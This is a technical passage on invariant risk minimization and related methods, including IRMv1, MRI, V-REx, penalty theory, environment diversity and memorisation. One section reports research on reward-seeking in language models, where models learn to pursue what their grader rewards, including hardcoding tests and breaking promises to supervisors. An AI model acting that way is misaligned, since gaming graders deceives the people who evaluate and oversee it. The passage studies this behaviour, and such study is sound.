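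The failure is milder in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST images 100 times with random settings. With the more reliable digit, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 should have been worse based on the exact solutions. In both cases, the run with the best training objective did about as badly on the test environment as always answering 0. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, especially when colour was the invariant feature.

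On the original dataset, IRMv1 easily beat ERM in test loss, but the run with the best training objective was still notably worse than always answering 0. Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment as well as the training environments to choose their IRMv1 settings, so somebody with only the training data should not expect to reach their 66.9% accuracy.

### Comparing environments directly

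A better criterion than IRMv1 might fix this problem. Huh and Baidya explained IRMv1's failure and proposed a replacement in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022). IRMv1 requires the average of *f*·*Y* to equal the average of *f*² within each environment, but it doesn't require either average to be the same across environments. The mixed rule in the table passes because both averages are 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, and IRMv1 doesn't compare the two environments.

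Their replacement, MRI, requires the average output given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label given the output. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of *f*·*Y* be the same in every environment. The mixed rule fails this test because the average for any linear predictor on the two-bit data is *w₁a* + *w₂b*, which varies with *b* unless the weight on colour, *w₂*, is zero.

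Huh and Baidya prove a general version for linear predictors. Suppose the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. The invariant features then contribute the same amount to the average of *f*·*Y* everywhere, so keeping that average constant requires the spurious features' contribution to be constant too. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and the correlations between spurious features and label vary in enough independent directions, this is possible only if the spurious features have zero weight. The constraint is linear, so with a convex loss there is a single best solution. IRMv1 has several local optima, and in an example with one invariant and one spurious feature, most of its training runs did not end at the invariant optimum.

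The assumption about labels is strong. The pneumonia detector described earlier catches 80% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients at both hospitals. With outputs and labels coded as ±1, the average of *f*·*Y* is 0.73 at Mount Sinai and 0.80 at NIH. MRI-v1 would penalise the detector for this difference, which arises only because pneumonia is much more common at Mount Sinai.

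Outside linear models, there is no proof that a predictor that passes MRI-v1 ignores the spurious feature, and MRI-v1 is only a necessary condition for full MRI invariance. On the two-bit data with the 10% digit error, the predictor 0.8·*X₁* + 0.5·*X₁X₂* passes because its average *f*·*Y* is 0.64 in every environment. Yet when the digit indicates +1, its output is 1.3 with one colour and 0.3 with the other. V-REx rejects the mixed rule, whose losses differ between environments, but it also passes some predictors that use colour. A predictor with a weight of 1.25 on the digit has equal losses in all environments whatever its weight on colour. Training would avoid both of these predictors because the digit rule has a lower loss, but the value of the criterion alone is not enough to rule them out.

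MRI-v1 did well in experiments on artificial images. Huh and Baidya trained networks on a variant of Colored MNIST in which the digit matched the label 90% of the time. The table shows results in the flipped test environment for networks trained with a method that enforces the constraints more exactly than a fixed penalty does. They trained the reference model on data in which colour was unrelated to the label.

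| Training method | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1 | 90% | 0.29 |
| Reference model | 94% | 0.24 |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 look equally good by accuracy, but the losses suggest that the IRMv1 network still depended on colour. With an ordinary fixed penalty, IRMv1 often drove the network to output zero for every input. On two benchmarks of natural photographs, neither method improved significantly on ERM. Huh and Baidya point out that both methods need the environments to contain overlapping kinds of input, and the environments in those benchmarks do not.

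### The same optimum in every environment

IRM's central idea is that one solution should be optimal in every environment. How much this guarantees depends on the objective being optimized. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, applied the idea to an objective that trains an encoder to spread the data out overall while packing each class into its own narrow range of directions. They required a single linear transformation of the representation to optimize this objective in every training environment.

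Their model has a stable feature that always matches the label and an environmental feature that disagrees with it at rate δ. An encoder that uses only the environmental feature meets the requirement exactly, even when δ differs between the training environments. The objective depends on δ only through δ(1 − δ). It measures how well separated the classes are, not which class is on which side. If δ goes from 1% in training to 99% later, the objective stays the same, but the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%.

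This is another case in which a predictor passes the test and still fails, but it does not count against IRM itself, because full IRM would reject the encoder as soon as two training environments had different values of δ. The result also covers only encoders that come close to the best value of the objective. At δ = 1%, with the coding precision set to 1, the environmental encoder reaches about 95% of that value. If every possible input can occur in training, encoders that reach the exact optimum make no errors after the reversal.

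Zhou, Bi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would reach the bad encoder. When they trained a network on Waterbirds with the plain objective, it classified only 10.9% of waterbirds over land correctly. That suggests the plain objective can favour the background, but the experiment didn't test the extra requirement.

They also prove a bound that relates invariance to error. Suppose that, within each class, the distribution of the representation differs between two environments by at most ρ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the class proportions are the same in both environments, the error of any fixed classifier on that representation differs between them by at most ρ. In the reversal example, ρ is 0.98 and the error rises by exactly 98 percentage points. A limit on ρ that covered the environments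 where people will use the model would be a real certificate, but the training data only give ρ between training environments.

### Invariant predictors with different worst cases

Even passing full IRM does not show how well a predictor will do in other environments. In the last section's example from Kamath and colleagues, IRM selects the invariant predictor with the higher worst-case loss. The example has two features, *X₁* and *X₂*, which can each be −1, 0 or +1. In every environment, the average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value. The three values of *X₁* are always equally common, while the share of zeros in *X₂* varies across environments from 0% to 100%.

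When *X₂* is zero, it carries no information about the label, like an inconclusive laboratory test. The relation between *X₂* and the label is the same in every environment, but zeros are more common in some environments than in others. Predicting 0.3·*X₂* therefore works best where *X₂* is never zero, and does no better than always predicting 0 where *X₂* is always zero. If fewer than a third of the *X₂* values are zero in every training environment, IRM selects *X₂* over *X₁*.

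A stricter criterion would catch this by requiring the outputs and labels to have the same joint distribution in every environment. But no predictor could pass it if a label were more common in one environment than another, as pneumonia is at Mount Sinai.

### Penalties that shrink a shortcut and penalties that remove it

In practice the penalty is rarely exactly zero, so it matters how much of a shortcut can remain when the penalty is small. Wang, He and Cui (2026) answer this question in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* with mathematics from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetism as it warms.

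In their basic model a feature passes through two weights in a row, *w* and θ. The product β = *w*θ is the feature's *loading*, or its influence on the output. Training minimises, apart from a constant,

−*a*·*w*θ + ½(*m* + λ₄γ)·*w*²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·*w*² + ½μ·θ²

Here *a* is the strength of the feature's signal about the label, *m* the curvature of the loss, μ the weight decay (an ordinary penalty on large weights) and γ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The penalty with strength λ₂ is quadratic in the weights, and the one with strength λ₄ is quartic. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

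(μ + λ₂γ)·*w* = θ·(*a* − (*m* + λ₄γ)β) and μθ = *w*·(*a* − (*m* + λ₄γ)β)

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling *w*θ leads to the loading at which training settles:

|β| = max(0, |*a*| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (*m* + λ₄γ)

The quartic strength appears only in the denominator, so it can make the loading small but never zero. The quadratic strength reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite value. With a signal of 0.5, weight decay of 0.1, and sensitivity and curvature of 1, the formula gives:

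| Penalty | Strength | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.400 |
| Quartic | 10 | 0.036 |
| Quartic | 100 | 0.004 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.168 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.042 |
| Quadratic | 2.4 | 0 |

The quartic and quadratic penalties behave differently when the loading is near zero. The benefit of using the shortcut a little is proportional to *w*θ, a product of two small numbers. A quartic penalty is proportional to the square of that product, so the benefit always exceeds the penalty when the loading is small enough. A quadratic penalty is as large as the benefit even near zero and can cancel it completely. At a quartic strength of 10, the penalised quantity, ½γβ², has fallen from 0.08 to about 0.0007, under 1% of its original value, but the loading is still 9% of what it was.

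Quadratic penalties need weight decay to have any effect. If μ is zero, λ₂ drops out of the formula and the loading stays at *a*/*m* however strong the penalty is, because the network can lower the penalty without changing any predictions by shrinking *w* and enlarging θ to compensate.

A quadratic penalty can also remove stable features, but it must be stronger to remove those that are less sensitive to the environment. A feature with the same signal and a sensitivity of 0.1 would disappear at a strength of 24, so any strength between 2.4 and 24 would remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature.

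Wang and colleagues expand existing methods around zero loading to see which kind of penalty each one contains.

| Method | What it does | Leading term | Predicted effect on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, full | Matches the means and covariances of features across environments | Quadratic | Removes it at a finite strength |
| CORAL, covariances only | Matches covariances | Quartic | Shrinks it gradually |
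| Fishr | Matches how much the loss gradients vary between examples | Quartic | Shrinks it gradually |
| V-REx | Penalises the variance of the loss | Quartic, if always answering 0 has the same loss in every environment | Shrinks it gradually |
| IRMv1 | Penalises the squared derivative | Quartic, with higher terms of both signs | Uneven, with sharp drops at high strength |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the environments with the highest loss | Changes the signal and curvature | Reduces it, then may level off above zero |

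The leading term of the V-REx penalty is proportional to the variance of the signal *a* across environments. For IRMv1, the leading term is proportional to the average of *a*², which is positive even for a perfectly stable feature. IRMv1 therefore penalises any small use of any predictive feature, and for a stable feature the penalty returns to zero only at the correct loading. This may partly explain why the IRMv1 networks of Huh and Baidya so often ended up outputting zero.

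A quadratic penalty does not help if it measures the wrong quantity. On the two-bit data, each colour makes up half the examples in every environment, so a penalty on differences in feature means would be zero whatever weight the model gave to colour.

### How the theory did in experiments

In the two-weight model, the predicted points at which a shortcut first appears matched the measured ones to within 0.000005, which mostly confirms the algebra. A better test used ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, with one to three hidden layers. Their artificial data contained one stable feature, one shortcut and some noise. The qualitative pattern still held, in that methods with a quadratic term suppressed the shortcut at finite strength, while methods with a quartic leading term mostly left some of it. The strengths at which this happened varied between networks, and the higher-order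 terms produced different behaviour at large strengths.

Wang and colleagues also used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. The marker alone had an AUC of 0.85 in training and 0.15 in the test environments. When all four training environments contained the same digit images, several methods succeeded. V-REx reduced the network's response to the marker to 0.6% of ERM's and raised the test AUC from 0.215 to 0.735, close to the 0.75 that perfect digit recognition would give. Mean matching, a quadratic method, did about as well. So a quartic penalty like V-REx's can be good enough in practice, even though it never removes the shortcut entirely.

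The results were much worse when each environment had its own digit images, matched for content but fewer in number. At the reported penalty strength, V-REx cut the response to the marker to 8.8% of ERM's, and the network still separated the digits well when the marker's effect was averaged out. But its test AUC was only 0.545, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty had also shrunk the differences in output between digits, so a small remaining response to the marker could still change the ranking. Fishr, at a high penalty strength, reduced the marker response to 1.3% and had a test AUC of 0.543. An absolute measure of shortcut use can therefore be misleadingly low when the model's other signals have become just as weak, even if it is measured by adding and removing the shortcut.

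Each of these figures comes from just one of the many strengths that were tried. The successful runs used strengths of 30,000 for V-REx and 30 million for Fishr, and the theory does not give such values in advance for a real network.

The loading formula is exact only for the two-weight model. For other smooth objectives it is an approximation that holds near the point where the loading reaches zero, and for ReLU networks the derivation applies only within a region where the same units stay active. The formula doesn't cover the mixed rule on the two-bit data, because that rule's weight on colour is far from zero.

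Applying the theory also requires knowing which combinations of features are sensitive to the environment, and examining features one at a time can be misleading. In another experiment, one feature contained the signal plus an offset that varied by environment, and a second contained the same offset with the opposite sign. Each was unstable alone, but their sum was stable. Penalising the features separately destroyed the useful sum along with the shortcut. A penalty that accounted for how the features varied together kept the sum and suppressed the shortcut. However, Wang and colleagues built that penalty from the true sensitivities, which they knew because they had generated the data. They note that associations observed in finitely many training environments do not determine those sensitivities without further assumptions or causal knowledge.

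## Spurious correlations the training environments do not expose

Suppose two hospitals print a marker on bedside X-rays, and both reserve their bedside machines for the sickest patients. The marker then predicts pneumonia equally well at both hospitals. IRM, V-REx and any other criterion that compares only these two hospitals will treat the marker as an invariant feature, however much data the hospitals supply. Premise 3 rules out such cases by assuming that the training environments vary every shortcut that matters. Premise 4 assumes that whatever is stable across those environments stays stable elsewhere. Nobody can check either premise on the training data alone, but there are theorems about how many environments are needed to expose a set of shortcuts and how different they must be.

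### More shortcuts than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out the number for a simple model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and each feature is the label times a mean, plus Gaussian noise:

*Z₁* = *y*·*m* + noise, *Z₂* = *y*·*sₑ* + noise

*Z₁* contains the invariant features, whose mean *m* and noise level are the same in every environment. *Z₂* contains the spurious features, whose mean *sₑ* and noise variance σₑ² depend on the environment *e*. The input mixes *Z₁* and *Z₂* without losing information, and each environment has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

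Suppose the mixture and the representation are both linear. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every useful representation that passes full IRM ignores *Z₂*. This guarantee requires fewer environments than the 2019 guarantee for linear models. If there are not more environments than spurious dimensions, and the vectors *sₑ* are linearly independent, some passing representation uses *Z₂* and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on *Z₁* alone. IRM minimises the training loss among passing predictors, so its solution relies on spurious features.

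The proof constructs a weighted sum of the spurious features that looks stable across the training environments. With weights *p* of length 1, the best coefficient on *p*·*Z₂* is 2(*p*·*sₑ*)/σₑ². This coefficient is the same in every environment if *p*·*sₑ* = *c*·σₑ² for a single constant *c*. That gives one equation per environment and one unknown weight per spurious dimension, so a solution exists if there are at least as many spurious dimensions as environments.

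Suppose two hospitals have two spurious features, such as the brightness of the marker and the tightness of the crop. All noise has variance 1, both labels are equally common, and the one invariant feature has a mean of 1. The spurious means are (2, 1) at the first hospital and (1, 2) at the second. Neither spurious feature is stable by itself, but at both hospitals their sum is 3 times the label plus the same amount of noise. A predictor that uses only the sum would therefore pass IRM, IRMv1, V-REx and equalised odds. The last column of the table shows a third hospital with means (−2, −1), where both correlations are reversed.

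| Predictor | Error at both training hospitals | Error at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the spurious features only | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Best combination, 2·*Z₁* + 3·(sum) | 1.0% | 93.2% |

IRM selects the combination in the last row. ERM does too, because the two training hospitals mirror each other, so the IRM condition has no effect here. The middle row illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which shows that a predictor can pass the invariance test using *only* spurious features and still beat the invariant predictor in training. With reasonably balanced classes, this happens wherever the combined spurious signal is stronger relative to its noise than the invariant signal (2.12 versus 1 in this example).

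A third training hospital would expose the sum if its two means did not add up to 3, for example if they were (2, −1). A hospital with means (3, 0) would not expose it, even though there would then be three environments and only two spurious dimensions. Like the 2019 guarantee, the theorem treats such coincidences as having probability zero and excludes them, but hospitals that buy the same scanners and follow the same guidelines may not differ in a way that exposes the sum.

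### Invariant only near the training data

A neural network can also treat one region of the input space differently from another. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on the training environments and ERM elsewhere:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw balls around the means of each training environment, large enough to hold almost all of its examples.
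2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, let it output the invariant and spurious features together.
4. On top, put the classifier that ERM would fit to all the features.

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise nearly always falls at about the same distance from the mean, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of it. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and noise of variance 1, the typical distance is about 32. If the balls have a radius of 39, the theorem bounds the share of training data outside them at about 3 in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of that share. New patients from the training hospitals would also fall inside the balls, so the problem is not overfitting, and an ordinary validation set would not reveal it.

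Suppose there are ten training environments, and a new one has a spurious mean at least 134 away from all the balls' centres. The predictor then agrees with ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the spurious correlations have also reversed strongly enough, its error exceeds 97%. (This last step assumes that ERM's use of the spurious features was reasonably predictive in every training environment.)

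The distance condition excludes some reversals. If an environment exactly reverses one of the training environments, its examples fall inside the existing balls, where the predictor ignores the spurious features and does well. Similarly, the test environment in Colored MNIST pairs colours and labels in new proportions, but both colours, red and green, already appear in the training images. The construction needs spurious features with values unlike any in the training data, such as the marks of a new kind of scanner.

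The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but gradient descent might never find it. The training objective does slightly favor it, because ERM's classifier has a lower loss on the few examples outside the balls and the penalty there is tiny. Its existence is already a problem for a certificate, because it and the invariant predictor have practically the same outputs on the training environments, so a test on those outputs would have to certify both or neither.

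Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM. They argue that if the training environments cover the range of possible environments, ERM would do just as well, and if they do not, IRM has no guarantee. This seems right about guarantees for non-linear models, but it is too strong as a claim about training. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the reversed colours of Colored MNIST, where the training environments covered the possible inputs but not the possible correlations.

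### How different the environments are

The number of environments doesn't measure how much each one adds. A third training hospital with spurious means (3, 0.1) would satisfy the linear theorem as well as one with means (2, −1), but its means sum to 3.1, which would take a great deal of data to distinguish from 3. Zhou and colleagues, whose result on unidentifiable linear models was discussed under premise 3, replace the count with a measure of diversity, γ.

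For each set of values of the invariant features, consider the largest gap between any two environments in the average of any one spurious feature. γ is the root mean square of this gap over all values of the invariant features.

The paper's main model has *d* features, of which *k* are invariant. The label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features are again the label times *sₑ*, plus noise. γ is the largest difference between two environments in any one component of *sₑ*, so a large γ shows only that at least one spurious feature varies. For the two original hospitals γ is 1, even though the sum of the two features doesn't vary.

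To cover every direction, Zhou and colleagues add up the differences between all pairs of environments in a matrix:

*F* = Σ (*sₑ* − *sₑ′*)(*sₑ* − *sₑ′*)ᵀ

If *F* has full rank, *d* − *k*, every combination of spurious features changes between at least two environments. Apart from rare cancellations, the invariant features are then the only set of *k* directions that satisfies the invariance condition. Full rank requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, the same threshold as in the earlier theorem. Full rank is sufficient but not always necessary, so fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

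The smallest eigenvalue of *F* measures how well the environments expose the least visible combination. The example gives these values:

| Training hospitals | Diversity γ | Smallest eigenvalue of *F* |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| The same two and (3, 0.1) | 2 | 0.0026 |
| The same two and (2, −1) | 3 | 0.79 |

The two candidates for the third hospital have similar values of γ, but their smallest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 300. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue, so the first candidate would need roughly 300 times as much data as the second.

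If *sₑ* is the same in every environment, γ is zero and every set of directions passes, so no amount of data helps. When the environments do differ, and *F* has no eigenvalue much smaller than γ², there is a critical number of examples per environment:

*n** = *C* · *k*(*d* − *k*) / (number of environments × γ²)

*C* depends on the noise and on how the features correlate. The product *k*(*d* − *k*) is the number of parameters needed to specify *k* directions among *d*. No method can guarantee an error smaller than a fixed constant when *n* is below half of *n**, but the best achievable squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n* once *n* is above twice *n**.

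With 20 features, 4 of them invariant, *k*(*d* − *k*) is 64 and full rank requires 17 environments. The critical size is then about 15·*C* examples per environment at γ = 0.5, and 376·*C* at γ = 0.1. Doubling the number of environments without making them more diverse halves the number of examples needed from each but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling γ cuts the total by three quarters.

Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, but only four environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features they correctly identified from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%. Success with so few environments doesn't contradict the theory, because the task was only to identify which of the 20 given features were invariant, which is much easier than finding arbitrary combinations.

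Zhou and colleagues describe problems that they believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Each problem hides one predictive direction among many inputs and adds one spurious feature whose strength differs between environments. Two environments are enough to create such a problem. Related results about finding a hidden cluster in a random network motivate the assumption that the search for the hidden direction is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive the assumption from those results.

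The hard part of this construction is finding the useful signal. The shortcut is a single input whose covariance with the label visibly changes between environments, so there is no reason to expect a test to miss it.

### Diversity in image benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared low and high diversity on three image datasets. On Colored MNIST, they varied the difference between the environments' colour-flip rates from 0 to 0.8. A greyscale model reached 93% on their version, so it has less label noise than the original. The other two datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. For these two, the comparison also includes GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

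| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79% | 87% |

Zhou and colleagues used only a proxy for diversity on CelebA and Waterbirds. They reduced the strength of the environments' shared spurious correlation from 0.9 to 0, which makes the shortcut less useful to any method. ERM, which never compares environments, gained 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds, while IRM gained 8 and 12. These gains are therefore weak evidence that diversity helps an invariance criterion find the right features.

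The Colored MNIST result is closer to the theory but still hard to interpret. IRM improved by 23 points and ERM by 22, so most of the improvement can't be due to the penalty. IRM was also 7 points ahead at zero diversity, where the environments have the same distribution and comparing them gives no information about colour. The penalty probably helped there in some other way, perhaps by limiting the network's confidence.

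A practical version of the measure uses the internal features of a network trained with ERM. It computes the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then takes the median of those ranges. The median was 0.12 on the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST and 0.45 on the high-diversity version. A low value is a good reason to collect more varied data, but a high value does not rule out a shortcut whose correlation with the label is the same in every training environment, because the median can be high even when some features' ranges are zero.

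The same number also cannot certify a finished model. When Zhou and colleagues calculated it on a network's features during IRM training, it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 as the network relied less on colour. A low value on its own can therefore mean either that the environments expose no shortcut or that the network has stopped encoding one.

### Environments inferred from the data

Often the training data is one large dataset with no environment labels. Some methods then split the data into groups and apply the invariance penalty as if each group were an environment. A common procedure, EIIL, starts with a reference model that relies on shortcuts and searches for the split on which that model most violates invariance. This split tends to separate a majority of examples where the shortcut works from a minority where it fails.

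*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that the groups must meet. The paper assumes that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label.

**Falsity exposure** requires that any function of the spurious features that has the same relation to the label in every group be unrelated to the label. If a function violates this condition, the best predictor that passes the test will use it.

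Every group must have the same label proportions. Otherwise the invariance criterion rejects predictors that don't use the shortcut, as the IRM condition rejected the pneumonia detector with equal detection rates at Mount Sinai and NIH.

The majority and minority split can fail the first condition when there are two shortcuts. Suppose that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and a patch in the corner agrees 80% of the time, independently given the label. The reference model predicts from colour whenever the two disagree, so colour agrees with the label in all of the majority group and none of the minority group, and the penalty strongly discourages using it. The patch agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so it passes as invariant.

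Chen and colleagues built a version of MNIST with two such shortcuts and 25% label noise, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. When they chose settings using data like the training set, EIIL with the IRM penalty scored 50.6% on the test set, the same as ERM. Splitting the data with perfect knowledge of the majority and minority raised the score only to 50.7%, so the problem was the kind of split rather than errors in making it.

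The paper's method, SCILL, repeatedly divides the data by the reference model's output until that output barely predicts the label within any group. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels. SCILL scored 62.5%, but fell back to 51.0% without the reweighting.

Natural-language data can also fail the second condition. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. Chen and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are no longer a reliable sign that one sentence implies the other. ERM scored 64.9%. With the IRM penalty, EIIL scored 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Balancing the labels in EIIL's groups without changing the split did not help.

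SCILL's guarantee holds only with an ideal reference model, one that uses spurious features alone and predicts as well as those features allow. Anyone who could build that model would already have captured every shortcut in the data. With a real reference model, passing the test on inferred groups is evidence about the shortcuts the reference model used. A shortcut it missed can still pass, for the same reason as the patch.

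### Seeking reward in every training environment

Adding more varied environments is the natural way to expose a hidden shortcut, but it cannot expose one that all the environments share by design. Reinforcement learning of language models may be an example. The model attempts tasks, and a grader, often another program, scores the results. Each task together with its grader serves as an environment.

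A toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

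Seeking reward means working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which need not involve cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could make its code pass by hardcoding the tests' answers, but reasons that a grader would probably notice and so writes the code properly. It behaves the same as a model that simply did what the user asked.

We can further infer that an invariance test would count "do what the grader rewards" as stable, if we treat the strategy as the feature and the reward as the label. The strategy has the same relation to reward in every task, because every task has a grader. A narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, earns reward only where the grader overlooks it, so varied tasks expose it. If some graders make mistakes, the intended behaviour earns less on those tasks, and it could even look less stable than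 doing what the grader rewards.

The strategy is spurious only relative to environments outside training, where there is no grader or the grader rewards something the designers do not want. Adding training tasks that score the intended behaviour more accurately would improve the grading, but the new score would become the reward, which a reward-seeking model could still pursue.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare reward-seeking to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards some feature *f*, such as a particular coding style, while another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Then

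grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards it − rate of *f* when the other authority wants it

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the other authority has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to the open model gpt-oss-120b before and after training that taught the model to exploit graders. The gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

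They then tested several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another experiment, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on its willingness to break a promise to a supervisor late in training than early on. These results come from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

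## Why a perfect fit to the training data passes automatically

Premise 1 requires the value measured on the training data to reflect the true distributions of the training environments. The examples so far mostly assumed this by using exact probabilities. In practice, people compute the penalty on a finite sample, usually the training data itself. If the network has memorised the labels in that sample, it meets the IRM condition and has a penalty of zero under both IRMv1 and V-REx, whatever features it uses.

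The proof comes from Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), and takes only a few lines:

1. The loss is never negative, so *Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)* ≥ 0 for every classifier *w̄* in every environment *e*.
2. Suppose the model *w∘Φ* fits every training example perfectly, so that *Rᵉ(w∘Φ)* = 0 in every environment.
3. No other classifier on top of Φ can then have a lower loss in any environment. This makes *w* optimal in all of them at once, which is the IRM condition.
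4. The sum of the losses is also zero, the lowest possible value, so the model solves the whole IRM problem.

The argument holds for any representation Φ. A network that uses the grass to memorise its training pictures is as good a solution to IRM as one that recognises cows, so IRM becomes the same problem as ERM.

IRMv1 has the same weakness. It penalises the derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a scale factor on the predictions, evaluated at scale 1. When the loss is zero, this derivative must also be zero, because otherwise a small change of scale in one direction would make the loss negative. V-REx penalises the variance of the losses across environments, which is zero when every loss is zero. A penalty that matches predictions given the label is also zero, since all examples with the same label get the same correct prediction in every environment. Penalties such as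 CORAL are an exception because they compare the features themselves, and a loss of zero does not force the features to have the same distribution in every environment.

The true distributions can look very different. Take a network that has memorised the noisy labels of Colored MNIST and, on new images, outputs +1 or −1 according to colour. With the squared loss, its derivative is the average of *f*² minus the average of *f*·*Y*, which is 1 − 1 = 0 on the training images. On new images from the same two environments it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. (If the network followed the digit on new images instead, the derivative would be 0.5 in both environments, because such confident outputs would be wrong a quarter of the time. A penalty measured on new data therefore also needs careful interpretation.)

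### Almost perfect fits

The fit does not have to be perfect. Lin and colleagues show that if no environment's loss exceeds ε, the V-REx variance is at most ε². For IRMv1, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that

squared derivative ≤ 2 · *L* · δ

Here δ is the total training loss and *L* limits how fast the derivative changes with the scale. A large derivative would mean that rescaling the outputs could lower the loss a lot, but the loss can fall by at most δ. With the squared loss and outputs close to ±1, *L* is about 1. A total loss of 0.0005 then keeps the penalty in each environment below about 0.001, less than the 0.0018 penalty of ERM's colour-following predictor on the two-bit data.

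Classifiers more often train on the logistic loss, which gets close to zero but never reaches it. It depends on the *margin*, which is how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. If *m* is the output times the label, the loss at scale *w* is log(1 + e^(−*wm*)), and its derivative at *w* = 1 is −*m*/(1 + e^*m*). If every training example has the same margin, the values are:

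| Margin | Loss | Squared derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 |

These values are the same whether the margin comes from the animal, the grass or memorised specks in the picture. They barely register even a clear difference between environments. If a shortcut produces a margin of 5 at one hospital and 10 at another, the V-REx variance is only about 0.00001.

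A larger penalty weight does not solve the problem, because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce the penalty by making its outputs larger. Such a network never meets the exact IRM condition with this loss, since larger outputs always lower the loss further. Kamath and colleagues therefore amend the definition so that a representation counts as invariant if, for every tolerance, a single classifier comes within that tolerance of the best loss in every environment. A representation that separates the training examples perfectly meets the amended definition.

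### Noise-free labels and unlimited data

Unlimited data rule out memorisation, but if the labels contain no noise, many different classifiers can still have an error of zero. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two features. In terms of cows and camels, let the animal be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the background be +1 for pasture and −1 for sand. The animal alone determines the label, and the background agrees with it more than half the time, at a rate that varies by environment. Now classify by the sign of

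*a* · animal + *b* · background

Every such classifier with *a* greater than |*b*| is always right, including the one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9. No classifier can have an error rate below zero, so they all meet the IRM condition for the error rate, and more environments would not eliminate any of them. With the logistic loss, their losses are not exactly equal, but multiplying both weights in this example by 100 gives margins of at least 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

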